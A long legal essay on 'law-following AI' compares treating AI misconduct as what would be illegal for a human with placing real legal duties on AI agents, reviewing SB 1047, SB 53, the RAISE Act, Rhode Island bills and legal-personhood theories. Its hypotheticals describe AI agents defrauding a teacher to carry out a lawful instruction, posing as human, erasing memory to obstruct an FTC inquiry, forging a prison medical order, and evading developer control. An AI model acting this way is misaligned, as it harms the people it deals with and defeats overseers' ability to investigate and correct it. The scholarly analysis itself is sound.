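A sceptic could reply that the problem is only about the word "illegal". Developers want agents that do not defraud, hack or blackmail people, and they can write rules against these acts. An agent could follow those rules without having a legal duty to, just as a chess program can obey the rules of chess without owing anyone a duty to do so.

O'Keefe's early work supports the sceptic to some extent. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, his 2022 post introducing the idea, he said he had defined it as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules". This definition does not require the rules to impose duties on AI systems. He added that he did not want AI to follow all laws, which seemed hard and unnecessary. If somebody has to choose the rules anyway, they might as well list the forbidden acts without referring to the law.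 Another participant went further and asked whether it would be better to encode what we want from AI directly.

A list of forbidden acts would leave out much of what a list of laws contains. Suppose a developer tells an agent never to state a falsehood in order to get or save money. This rule would have stopped the espresso-machine email. But it would also stop a buyer's agent from claiming that it cannot go above $3,000 when it can, a common bluff that American law does not usually treat as fraud. And it would let an agent cheat the teacher with true statements that left out something important, which can be fraud. The developer could add rules for bluffs and half-truths, and more as new cases came up. But American courts have been working on such questions since Congress passed the mail-fraud statute in 1872, and the developer would be repeating that work with less experience.

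Kolt and colleagues make a similar point about the rules that AI companies write. They say that guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios, whereas the law has many decided cases and established methods for interpreting them. The law also sets different rules for different roles, so an agent that negotiates purchases for consumers would have to follow different rules from one that works in a government agency.

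When a legislature amends a statute or a court reinterprets it, an agent's instruction to follow the law also applies to the new version without being rewritten, whereas someone would have to edit a list. Kolt and colleagues admit that this advantage is partly theoretical, because engineers would still have to get the changes into the AI systems and the tests.

They also argue that a democratic legislature has more authority to set limits on AI than a company does. This objection applies only to lists that companies write, since a legislature could write one too. A legislature's list would have the same trouble with bluffs and half-truths.

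Another supposed advantage of law over moral principles, according to the workshop proceedings, is that law has procedures for settling disagreements about what it requires. But if AI agents owe no duties, a court would rarely need to decide whether an agent's act was illegal, because the question would come up only if another rule made it matter, such as a funding condition or a contract. An agent could learn a great deal from past decisions about humans, but there would be few new decisions about acts that only AI agents perform.

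The sceptic does not really need the list, though, because a developer or legislature could tell agents in a single sentence not to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it. This rule covers fraud, with all its exceptions, and changes with the law, without placing any duty on an AI system. It is also the Fictive Approach, so a sceptic who proposes it has accepted that the problem needs an answer and has chosen a simple one. The rule works well for the espresso-machine email, because any human could have typed it. It is harder to apply to an agent that makes a thousand copies of itself and has each write to a different teacher.

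## Is it enough to ask whether a human would have broken the law?

The Fictive Approach gives the sentence "that AI broke the law" a meaning without changing the law. It has four steps:

1. Describe what the AI agent did.
2. Imagine that a human did it instead.
3. Work out whether that human would have broken the law.
4. If so, say as shorthand that the agent broke the law.

The espresso-machine email is an easy case because it was a false statement written to get money. An employee who sent it across a state border would have committed wire fraud, so one can say that the agent did too. O'Keefe calls such claims about agents "a convenient shorthand" for the longer statement about what a human would have done.

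The description has to include what the agent knew. If a supplier's website had wrongly listed 200 machines in stock, an employee who relied on it would have made an honest mistake, and the agent would not count as a fraudster either. An agent's knowledge may be easier to check than an employee's, because software can log every page it opens.

O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach, which would place real duties on AI systems, but claims only that it is better "in some cases". He thinks the Fictive Approach has several attractions. Legislators would not have to make AI agents legal persons or invent a new legal category for them. The approach might also fit ordinary speech, since people who say "Claude committed copyright infringement" probably mean it in the fictive sense. This is uncertain, because most of them have presumably never considered whether Claude has legal duties. But even O'Keefe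 and colleagues, who want to impose such duties, use the fictive sense when they warn that AI agents will be able to do things "that would be illegal if performed by humans".

### The comparison with an immune king

O'Keefe also points out that lawyers already reason in a similar way about people who are immune from prosecution. Even if no court can try the King of England, we can still call his actions unlawful by asking what would have happened if he had not been immune.

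This comparison supports the Fictive Approach less than it seems to. Immunity usually protects a person from the courts without removing the duty to obey the law. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, says that people with diplomatic immunity have a duty to respect the laws of the country they are in. In 1997, a drunk Georgian diplomat caused a crash in Washington that killed a 16-year-old girl. Georgia waived his immunity, and he pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. Because the waiver came after the crash, he could be guilty only if he already had that duty when he crashed.

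An AI agent has no immunity for anyone to waive. To make the espresso-machine email illegal, one would have to add a duty that the agent did not have when it sent the email. (Some lawyers read the old maxim that the king can do no wrong as meaning that he has no such duties. On that reading, the king is more like the agent, but then his acts are not really unlawful either.)

The difference could affect the liability of people who help. Someone who helps an immune diplomat commit fraud has helped to commit a crime. But suppose a friend of the principal discovers the agent's scheme and lends the agent a bank account. Aiding and abetting normally requires that somebody committed an offence, and the agent did not commit one. The friend might still be guilty of some other crime.

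Federal criminal law already fills part of this gap with a fiction of its own. A person who wilfully causes an act is punishable for it if the act would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another". Prosecutors can use this rule against someone who acts through an innocent intermediary, such as a courier who does not know what is in the parcel. It would probably cover a principal who deliberately got an agent to lie to the teacher, but it would not cover the actual principal, who knew nothing about the lie.

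The weakness in the comparison does not affect O'Keefe's main point that we can talk intelligibly about whether an act is legal even when no court could punish it. A developer who tells an agent not to do anything illegal needs the agent to understand the instruction, and a fictive meaning of "illegal" is enough for that.

### Laws that already use the test

Legislators have used the same comparison in several bills about dangerous AI systems. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

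One kind of critical harm was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight and whose conduct "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime". The crime had to be one in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a developer's violation led to death, injury or property damage, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry before the veto.

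Exactly a year later, California enacted a weaker law, SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, the human comparison now helps define a "catastrophic risk". The definition covers conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" if a human had committed it. The conduct must risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage or loss, in a single incident.

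SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it does not forbid them from releasing a risky model. If such a risk leads to harm, the developer has to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The espresso-machine email is roughly theft by false pretence, but no one would have to report such thefts unless the agent took $4,000 each from more than 250,000 teachers, a total of over $1 billion.

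New York also narrowed its use of the human comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the bill introduced there in March 2025 used the broad wording of SB 1047, as did a bill in Illinois. The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the comparison only for the four crimes on California's list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. When the Act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a large developer that fails to do so could pay up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act does not give victims a right to sue.

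Rhode Island bill H 5224, the General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have given victims that right. It would have made the developer of a very expensive model liable if the model injured someone who was not using it, through conduct that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The developer would have been liable only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

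This describes the espresso-machine case almost exactly, because the principal gave a lawful instruction and the agent chose fraud. The teacher still might not have won, because the bill covered only injuries that would count as "actual harm" in an ordinary negligence claim, and courts often hesitate to compensate purely financial losses in such claims.

Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill, objecting that it conflated negligence with intentional torts and crimes, which require different mental states (Gilrein, 2025). This objection seems wrong, since the bill lists them as alternatives and each would keep its own elements. In February 2025, a House committee recommended that the bill be "held for further study", according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 5224* (2025).

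Two of the sponsors tried again a year later. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), or H 8052, covers AI systems of any size and no longer mentions "actual harm", so the teacher would have a better chance. Gilrein (2026) testified against it, arguing that holding developers liable no matter how careful they were would remove their incentive to invest in safety. This argument is not very convincing, because a developer that prevented more injuries would have fewer to pay for.

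A better objection to H 8052 is that it might protect developers too much. It gives them an "absolute defense" if their system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The defense also applies to claims under existing law, so a victim who could win a product liability case today might lose it if the AI system met that standard.

The European Union uses the idea only as guidance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, an appendix to the final Code still lists "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk. Developers are meant to consider this item when they assess their models, but it does not make anyone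 liable when a model behaves lawlessly.

The second draft of the Code compared the model with "similarly situated persons", as the Fictive Approach does. It also counted a model as lawless if it acted without reasonable regard to "the legally protected interests of affected persons". A developer can apply this second test to the teacher's case without imagining a human, because the law protects the teacher's savings and the agent disregarded that protection. But a shop that wins customers from a rival also harms the rival's interests, usually lawfully. To distinguish fraud from lawful competition, a developer would probably still have to ask what a person in the agent's position would be allowed to do.

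None of these texts places a duty on an AI system. The American ones place duties or liability on developers and use an imaginary human to define the relevant events, so a court could apply them without deciding whether software can break the law. The texts are good evidence that the Fictive Approach is workable for crimes like murder and theft, but weaker evidence about unusual cases, partly because the American definitions now or soon to be in force apply only to disasters.

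### Acts that no human could perform

O'Keefe's main objection is that AI agents may act in ways that humans cannot. They might copy themselves, talk to hundreds of people at once, use tools built only for AI agents, or reason in internal numerical states instead of words. In August 2025, he thought agents were still somewhat humanlike because they used software designed for people and worked at roughly human speed. If that changes, judges and jurors will have to ask whether a human would have broken the law by doing something no human can do. O'Keefe expects that answering would at least require unusually good reasoning by analogy, and that the question would more likely stop making sense.

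Some of his examples are less of a problem than others. A human can send the same false email to hundreds of people, and it is fraud even if he takes a week to do it. Copying is a harder case. If an agent makes a thousand copies of itself to write to a thousand teachers, the imaginary human could be one fraudster or a thousand conspirators, and the Fictive Approach does not specify how many people to imagine.

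O'Keefe's list also includes agents that erase their own memory. Suppose the teacher complains to the Federal Trade Commission, which writes to the principal to ask for records. The agent reads the letter before the principal does and erases everything it remembers about the teacher.

An employee who forgot about the teacher would not break any law, even if he had tried hard to forget her. He might commit a crime by lying about what he remembered, but he has no general duty to remember. But if he shredded his notebook to obstruct the investigation, he could go to prison for up to 20 years under the federal law against destroying records. A human could do either, and it is not obvious which one the agent did.

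The answer depends partly on how the AI agent's memory works. Many agents save notes in a file and read them later, and deleting that file is much like shredding a notebook. An agent might instead clear its context, the text the model is working with at that moment. This is more like forgetting, except that someone could have saved a copy of the context first, which nobody can do with an employee's thoughts.

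The reason for the agent's deletion also matters. Companies routinely discard old documents, and the Supreme Court said in Arthur Andersen v. United States (2005) that telling employees to follow a valid policy of this kind is not wrongful in ordinary circumstances. If the agent cleared its notes every night to protect customers' privacy, the deletion might be innocent. To show otherwise, an investigator might need the agent's record that it read the letter, which it may also have erased.

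A court could decide by asking why the law treats forgetting and shredding differently. People mostly cannot choose what they forget, and investigators could not have read their memories anyway. Neither reason applies to the agent, because it chose what to erase and an investigator could have read its memory. This suggests that the agent destroyed records. But a court that reasoned this way would be relying on the law's purpose and on facts about the agent, and would get little help from comparing the agent to an imaginary human.

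This case would also be hard under the Actual Approach. If the law placed a duty on the agent not to destroy records, a court would still have to decide whether its memory was a record. Courts have the same kind of difficulty whenever they apply an old statute to a new technology. The Actual Approach has the advantage that the court could consider the agent's memory directly, without first choosing a human equivalent.

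### Laws and doctrines made for AI

The Fictive Approach also cannot handle laws that only an AI agent could break. Suppose a state required every AI agent to say that it is an AI at the start of a phone call. A human who made the same call without saying so would not break this law, so under the Fictive Approach, an AI agent that did the same would not break it either.

This objection is correct, but legislators can avoid the problem by using the human comparison only where it works. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a separate kind of dangerous incident, with no reference to what a human would be guilty of. This is sensible, because a human employee can legally leave an employer's control by resigning. The state with the phone-call rule could also place the duty on people by forbidding anyone to operate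 an agent that does not identify itself, which is a law a human could break.

O'Keefe's third concern is that the Fictive Approach would discourage judges from developing new doctrines for AI systems, because its purpose is to avoid reasoning about AI systems in their own right. He thinks courts may need such doctrines, for example to apply laws that require a particular mental state. He accepts that this tension "may be surmountable".

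The Rhode Island bills suggest that a comparison with a human is enough. Under this new doctrine for AI, a court would presume that an AI system had the mental state a tort requires if a person who acted similarly in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer could offer evidence against this presumption, but could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

### Specifying the imaginary human

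A defender of the Fictive Approach can answer much of O'Keefe's main objection by describing the imaginary human in more detail. Some detail is necessary even in ordinary cases. Suppose the agent wins the teacher's trust by writing "I'm a real person, not a bot". If we replace the agent with a human, the sentence becomes true and is no longer a lie. The comparison gives the right answer only if the human also says something false about himself.

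Professional licences cause a similar problem. An agent that drafts a will for a paying customer is doing something a lawyer could lawfully do but a person without a licence usually could not. The phrase "if committed by a human" does not specify which of them to compare the agent with. Rhode Island's "adult human of sound mind" excludes children and people with certain mental illnesses, but it covers both lawyers and unlicensed people. A statute could solve this by treating agents as unlicensed unless a regulator has approved them.

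To decide whether someone was negligent, courts ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the circumstances. According to the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, the circumstances include any skills or knowledge the person has beyond those of most people, and courts compare a blind pedestrian with a reasonably careful person who is blind. A court could similarly imagine a person with the AI agent's information, abilities and role.

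In the memory case, this would be a person who can permanently erase any of his memories, which investigators could otherwise have read. If he erased his memories of the teacher after reading the Commission's letter, most jurors would probably say he had destroyed evidence. No court has judged such a person, but the question still makes sense.

Giving the human the agent's abilities can also make the standard more demanding. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who say that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". An ordinary human standard is enough to prevent that. But an agent that could check 10,000 safety records in a minute, and checks only the ten a human would have had time for, meets that standard while taking much less care than it could. The defence in the Rhode Island bills would apparently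 protect its developer, even though a person with the agent's abilities would have checked more records.

Adding these details makes past decisions less useful. Courts have convicted many people of sending false emails, but they have no experience of people who can delete chosen memories. If the imaginary human had every feature of the agent, he would be the agent with a legal duty added. A court would then ask the same question about the agent's conduct under either approach, and the only difference would be whether the duty was real.

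For crimes such as fraud and extortion, the imaginary human needs few unusual features. A developer could tell an agent not to do anything that would be illegal for an unlicensed employee with the agent's knowledge and abilities. This would rule out sending the espresso-machine email, drafting the will and probably erasing the memory. It would not help the teacher sue anyone, because a developer's instructions to its own software do not give her a legal claim.

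## Should the law place duties on AI systems without making them persons?

O'Keefe's Actual Approach would change the law to give AI agents legal duties of their own. A court could then ask whether the agent itself broke the law, without describing an imaginary human. O'Keefe writes that the sentence "that AI violated the Sherman Act" (the main American antitrust statute) would be just as true as the same sentence about Jane Doe, and would no longer be shorthand for something else.

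The agent would not become a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues would make it a "legal actor", a term they invented for an entity that meets two conditions:

1. The law recognises the entity as able to act, so that what it does counts as its own action.
2. The law places duties on the entity.

A legal actor must be able to act and must have legal duties. A dog can bite a postman but has no duty not to, so it is not a legal actor. Neither is a Spanish estate that no heir has accepted, which owes tax but never acts. If Congress extended the wire-fraud statute to AI agents as legal actors, sending the espresso-machine email would be the agent's own act and would breach its own duty.

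### Separating duties from rights

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law already grants rights without imposing matching duties. A newborn baby can inherit a house, for example, but cannot be sued for disturbing the neighbours. The law protects the baby's interests but imposes no duties on it, because it cannot reason about other people's rights or change its behaviour to respect them. O'Keefe and colleagues think duties without rights are equally possible, since an AI agent might be able to reason about other people's rights even if it had no interests for the law to protect.

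This is an argument from symmetry, and such arguments are not always reliable. Hohfeld's pairing of duties with claims supports the conclusion more directly. If the agent owed the retired teacher a duty, the teacher would have a claim against the agent, but the agent would not thereby gain a claim against anyone. Duties without rights are therefore at least coherent, although slavery, the main historical example, shows that they can be deeply unjust.

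### The knife that retracts its blade

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should bind an AI agent, though not an object such as a car, because an AI agent can understand laws, reason about them and try to comply. They think even existing systems can do this well enough to qualify provisionally for legal duties.

An AI agent counts as a legal actor if it is able to comply with the law, even if it is unwilling to. An AI henchman that understood the wire-fraud statute perfectly and ignored it would still qualify. If willingness were required, an agent that was unwilling to follow the law could never violate it.

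Some legal scholars object that AI systems are tools. Jack Balkin compares them to the golem, the clay servant made by a rabbi in Jewish legend, and says that when we criticise an algorithm we are really criticising its maker. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that we should blame the stabber, not the knife, for a stabbing. But they think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its own blade, it would be "perfectly reasonable to require it to do so".

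The example is a good argument for knives that retract, but it does not clearly show that the knife should have the duty. Some table saws already stop the blade when it touches skin. A legislature that wanted more such saws would require manufacturers to fit the device, and nobody would say the saw had broken the law if the device failed.

The saw only has to detect skin, but the knife has to distinguish murder from surgery and self-defence. Its manufacturer could not list every case in advance, so the knife itself would have to apply the law of homicide. That still doesn't explain why a court should hold the knife, as well as its manufacturer, to that law.

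### Does an AI agent lack something that responsibility requires?

A different objection is that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything because it has no consciousness, intentions or free will. Antonia Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, answers two versions of this objection in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (2021). The first is that the law cannot hold such an entity responsible. She thinks this is clearly wrong, because law is a human construct and lawmakers can give it whatever content they choose. Legal rules have often departed from the facts about who can act. Until 1957, for example, a married woman in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without her husband's consent, although she was able to make decisions.

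The second version is that the law should hold only "real" agents responsible, even though it could hold others responsible too. Waltermann replies that there may be no real agents, and that humans control their actions much less than they feel they do. She cites an experiment in which people unscrambled sentences and then had a chance to interrupt a conversation. Of those whose sentences contained words about rudeness, 67 percent interrupted, compared with 38 percent of a control group and 16 percent of those who had read polite words. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the brain caused people to move a particular finger, but they reported having chosen that finger themselves.

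This evidence is weaker than she suggests. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing many results like the one about rude words. Even if all the experiments are right, they show that people are often mistaken about why they act, not that people never act for reasons. Spending a week forging invoices is also not much like twitching a finger under a magnet.

But Waltermann's main conclusion doesn't depend on humans being puppets. She argues that anyone who wants to exclude AI systems from responsibility needs a reason beyond our feeling of being real agents. This seems right. One plausible reason the law addresses duties to people is that most people can understand rules and adjust their behaviour, and O'Keefe and colleagues apply the same criterion to AI agents. A criminal conviction also expresses blame, though, and it is less clear that blaming an AI agent makes sense. A legislature could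 avoid this problem by calling the agent's breach a violation and leaving out the language of guilt.

Bartosz Brozek and Marek Jakubiec, whom Waltermann discusses, offer the kind of further argument she asks for. They accept that the law could make machines responsible, but they predicted in 2017 that such rules would have no practical effect because ordinary people do not see machines as agents. That prediction seems less secure now that people say AI systems have infringed copyright. It may still be right about juries, who would have to take such a statement literally.

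### What happens when the agent breaks the law

Suppose the wire-fraud statute covers AI agents and a court finds that the agent defrauded the teacher. The agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay a fine or return her $4,000, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare AI henchmen to the "bad man" that Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, described in 1897. The bad man cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. Similarly, an AI henchman obeys the law only when breaking it might do its principal more harm than good, so threatening the henchman itself would accomplish nothing.

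A court could sanction the agent directly. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggested disabling an artificial agent, banning it from paid work for a time, or taking away its registration or assets. These measures could stop the agent from defrauding anyone else, as a prison sentence might stop a human fraudster. But they would deter only an agent that someone had designed to avoid them. The court would also have to decide whether to disable the copy that sent the email or every copy of the same model. O'Keefe accepts that courts may need new doctrines on when several copies count as one actor.

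For these reasons, O'Keefe and colleagues direct most of the enforcement at people. They give examples of the duties that a legislature could impose at each stage of an agent's life:

- Developers would have to take reasonable care to ensure that their agents are law-following.
- Nobody could knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, with some exceptions.
- Anyone who deploys an agent, which roughly means making it available to others, would be strictly liable if it is not law-following.
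- Anyone who knowingly uses an agent that is not law-following would be liable.

These are options, not a finished scheme. O'Keefe and colleagues are uncertain how much of this the law should require before a private company releases an agent. They are more confident that the law should require tests for AI agents used by government.

The agent's own duty matters here mainly as a standard for judging what it did. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a legislature could make developers liable in tort if their agent is not law-following, violates a legal duty that applies to it, and thereby causes harm. In a lawsuit against the developer, the teacher could use the court's finding of fraud to prove that the agent violated such a duty. They also suggest letting people recover purely financial losses that an agent causes by acting unlawfully, which would remove an obstacle the teacher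 would probably have faced under Rhode Island's 2025 bill.

The teacher could still lose on the first element. O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally, so one fraudulent email would not prove that the developer had built a henchman. She might need the results of the developer's tests, or evidence that the agent had cheated other people. Without such evidence, she could get nothing under this rule even if she proved that the agent committed fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues treat liability for a law-following agent's occasional lapses as a separate question.

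Like AI systems, corporations cannot be imprisoned, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law does more than fine them after a violation. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors who intentionally cause their company to break the law violate their duty of good faith to it. This last rule resembles the proposal for AI agents, because the humans who control an entity face consequences when it breaks the law. But a corporation usually also has money to lose, so its shareholders have a reason to care about its fines.

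For judging an ordinary fraud, comparing the AI system to a human, as the Rhode Island bills do, works about as well as placing an actual legal duty on the system. An actual duty adds more when a law applies only to AI agents.

### The AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a case in which an AI agent's lack of legal status leaves a victim with nobody to sue. A state prisoner has to take medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine, and the prisoner suffers the permanent damage.

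If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows lawsuits against state officials for violating constitutional rights. The state is immune in this example, but it will probably pay the damages for him. If the warden is an AI agent that issues orders through a computer system, the prisoner cannot sue it, because Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person". The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them. The state is still immune, and since no one else is liable, it has no damages to pay.

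O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that only agents that are demonstrably law-following should be allowed to do such jobs. Their argument is convincing, but it only supports testing AI wardens before using them. Suppose Congress had made the AI warden a legal actor and extended Section 1983 to it. The prisoner could then win a judgment against an agent with no money. The state might choose to pay, but it would have less reason to than it does for a human official. States protect human officials partly because few people would take the job if one lawsuit could ruin them, and that reason doesn't apply to an AI agent.

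The prisoner would do better with a claim against the government that used the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues propose something similar at the federal level. Congress could let people sue the United States for harm done by its AI henchmen and remove the immunities that would block the case. A state could do the same for its prisons. The state would then pay the prisoner, but his claim would still need a standard of lawful conduct for the AI warden, which a legal duty on the AI could provide.

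### Would developers hide behind their agents?

At the 2025 Cambridge workshop on law-following AI, the legal scholar Thomas Burri and others worried that making AI agents legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Daniel Leufer raised a related concern in 2020, writing that talk of AI agency "masks the human agency behind certain processes". If the teacher complained, the developer could tell her that the agent, not the company, had broken the law.

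O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling the agent an actor more accurately describes what its developer has done, which is to create and release something that acts. They argue that a company that does this should have a duty to make sure its creation follows the law. Waltermann argues more generally that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so lawmakers can hold an AI system responsible without relieving any human or company of responsibility. Existing law often works this way. An employee who defrauds a customer is liable, and in many cases the employer is too.

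O'Keefe and colleagues add that refusing to give AI agents duties has its own drawback. Under agency law, an employee has to obey only lawful instructions, and is personally liable for illegal acts even if the boss ordered them. These rules assume that anyone who acts for someone else has an independent duty to obey the law. A company that replaces its salesman with an AI agent removes one of the parties with that duty. This is a real loss, but a duty on the agent would only partly make up for it, because the salesman's duty protects customers by putting his savings and reputation at risk.

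These replies show that legal actor status does not have to protect developers, but it still might. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues contains two ideas that developers could use in their defence. One is Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's proposal to judge the behaviour of both the AI system and its developer, and to demand less care from the developer the more reasonably the system behaved. The other is the suggestion that it would be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when the agent behaved much more culpably, for example by using criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction. The principal in the espresso-machine case could cite this second idea to the teacher, since it describes what happened there.

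Both ideas may be fair, and neither requires the agent to be a legal actor. But they would probably be easier to argue in court if the law treated the agent as a wrongdoer. A legislature that created that legal status could reduce the risk by stating that an agent's breach is never a defence for anyone else. The report's conclusion leaves open whether law-following AI "objectionably" deflects responsibility from developers.

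### A trial without rights

Two other participants, Mihailis Diamantis and Claire Boine, argued that the proposed duties would be unworkable unless AI agents also had some rights, because a court could not otherwise judge fairly whether an agent had breached its duties. The agent might need procedural rights, such as rights to a lawyer and to appeal, and substantive rights that support a defence. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this "seems correct" and ask for research on which rights are necessary. They still think AI agents could have many fewer rights than most legal persons.

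The concession may go further than it needs to. If an AI agent has no interests, an unfair trial does not wrong it, but the trial would still need to be accurate. If the agent had honestly relied on a supplier's faulty stock list and nobody presented its log of the page, the court might call the mistake fraud. This error would mainly harm the developer, which might have to pay damages. The law could therefore secure a competent defence for the agent without giving it any rights, by giving the developer the right to hire a lawyer, produce the log and appeal.

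Defences do not clearly require rights either. Suppose an intruder is deleting the principal's files, and the agent stops him by locking him out of his own account on a shared server. If the law excuses a human who does this, it should presumably excuse the agent too. In Hohfeld's terms, this defence is only a privilege, so lawmakers could write it into the duty as an exception without giving the agent a claim against anyone.

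Protecting agents that obey the law is harder. A soldier who refuses an unlawful order can defend himself at a court-martial by showing that the order was unlawful. An AI agent that refuses to defraud teachers has no similar protection, and its principal can switch it off and look for one that will comply. O'Keefe and colleagues' rule against knowingly using an agent that is not law-following would help, because it would forbid the principal to use the replacement. This rule would again protect the public by placing a duty on a human.

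If the agent really has interests, however, shutting it down after an unfair trial could wrong it. A developer that wanted to avoid paying damages might defend the agent poorly, for example by blaming it for behaviour that the developer's training had caused.

### Is a legal actor already a person?

Each right given to a legal actor to make its trial fair would bring it closer to being a legal person. On some theories, it would be a legal person from the start.

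The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whom Waltermann cites on the artificiality of legal categories, argued in his *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) that a legal person is a set of duties and rights that lawyers treat as a unit, rather than a thing that has those duties and rights. He thought this was true even of human beings, whose personhood, unlike their biology, exists only in law. If Kelsen is right, placing duties on an AI agent might already be enough to make it a person.

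Kelsen might not have accepted this result. He thought that modern law regulates only human conduct, and he analysed a company's duties as duties of the people who act for it. On that view, a rule addressed to an AI agent would be a rule for its developer or user. This would be a more serious objection to the Actual Approach than a dispute over the word "person", but it seems to rest on how legal systems have worked so far. Nothing obvious prevents a legislature from attaching consequences to an AI agent's conduct and calling that conduct a breach.

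The legal philosopher Visa Kurki argues that an entity can have rights or duties without being a legal person, contrary to the traditional view. His *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) treats personhood as a cluster of elements that an entity can have separately, including owning property, making contracts, being able to sue and being legally responsible for wrongs. A legal actor would have legal responsibility but almost none of the benefits, so on Kurki's theory it would have one element of personhood without clearly being a person. The American scholar Lawrence Solum, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, made a similar point about AI in 1992. He wrote that the question of whether something should be a legal person reduces to which rights and duties it should have.

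The distinction between legal actors and legal persons is partly verbal, but the choice of word still has consequences because statutes and constitutions use the word "person." The Fourteenth Amendment, for instance, forbids states to deprive "any person" of property without due process of law. If a court decided that AI agents were persons because they had duties, it might have to decide whether this protection covered them. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by declaring that AI agents have the listed duties and are not persons for any other purpose. Some uncertainty would remain, because a statute cannot settle the meaning of the Constitution.

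### Keeping the question of rights open

O'Keefe sees an advantage in giving AI systems legal duties but not rights. Once the law recognises that an entity exists and places duties on it, giving it rights later becomes easier. But lawmakers need not do so, because duties without rights are coherent. Since nobody knows yet whether AI systems should have rights, he thinks it is useful to have the option.

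Someone who opposes rights for AI systems could see the same fact as a danger. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested to O'Keefe and colleagues that people may be strongly tempted to grant AI agents rights once the agents are economically, socially and legally significant. American corporations are a partial precedent. They could own property and make contracts from the beginning, but courts gradually gave them constitutional rights that few people had expected. In 2010, these came to include the right to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising.

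The temptation to make AI agents legal persons would probably exist, for the most part, whether or not they had duties. If agents run businesses, the people who trade with them will want enforceable contracts, and the agents' owners may want the same. Duties could add slightly to the temptation, because many people would find it unfair for a court to condemn an AI agent that was not allowed to appeal.

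The value of O'Keefe's option also depends on whether lawmakers could reverse their decision after using it. A legislature can repeal a duty on AI agents without taking anything away from them. Property rights would be much harder to withdraw, because by then the agents might own property that their creditors and business partners were relying on.

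## Should AI systems become legal persons or be housed in companies?

If AI agents were legal persons, many existing duties would apply to them as written. If Congress added them to the Dictionary Act's definition of "person", the espresso-machine email would breach the agent's own duty under the wire-fraud statute, and the Law-Grounding Problem would mostly disappear from federal law. If Congress made AI agents legal actors instead, it would have to specify their duties.

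The drawback is that the word "person" also appears in statutes that grant rights. The False Claims Act, for example, lets "a person" sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. A bookkeeping agent that noticed its principal overcharging Medicare could perhaps sue and claim a share. Congress would have to search the U.S. Code for such provisions or leave judges to decide when the context requires a narrower meaning. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest 2024) points out that American law has never had a single definition of a person, so exceptions of this kind would not be unusual.

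### Why make an AI a person?

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of AI and legal personality, distinguishes instrumental personality (who can act in law) from inherent personality (who ought to matter). A company is a legal person for instrumental reasons, while a baby is one because it matters. Most proposals for AI personhood are instrumental, so they do not depend on AI systems being conscious.

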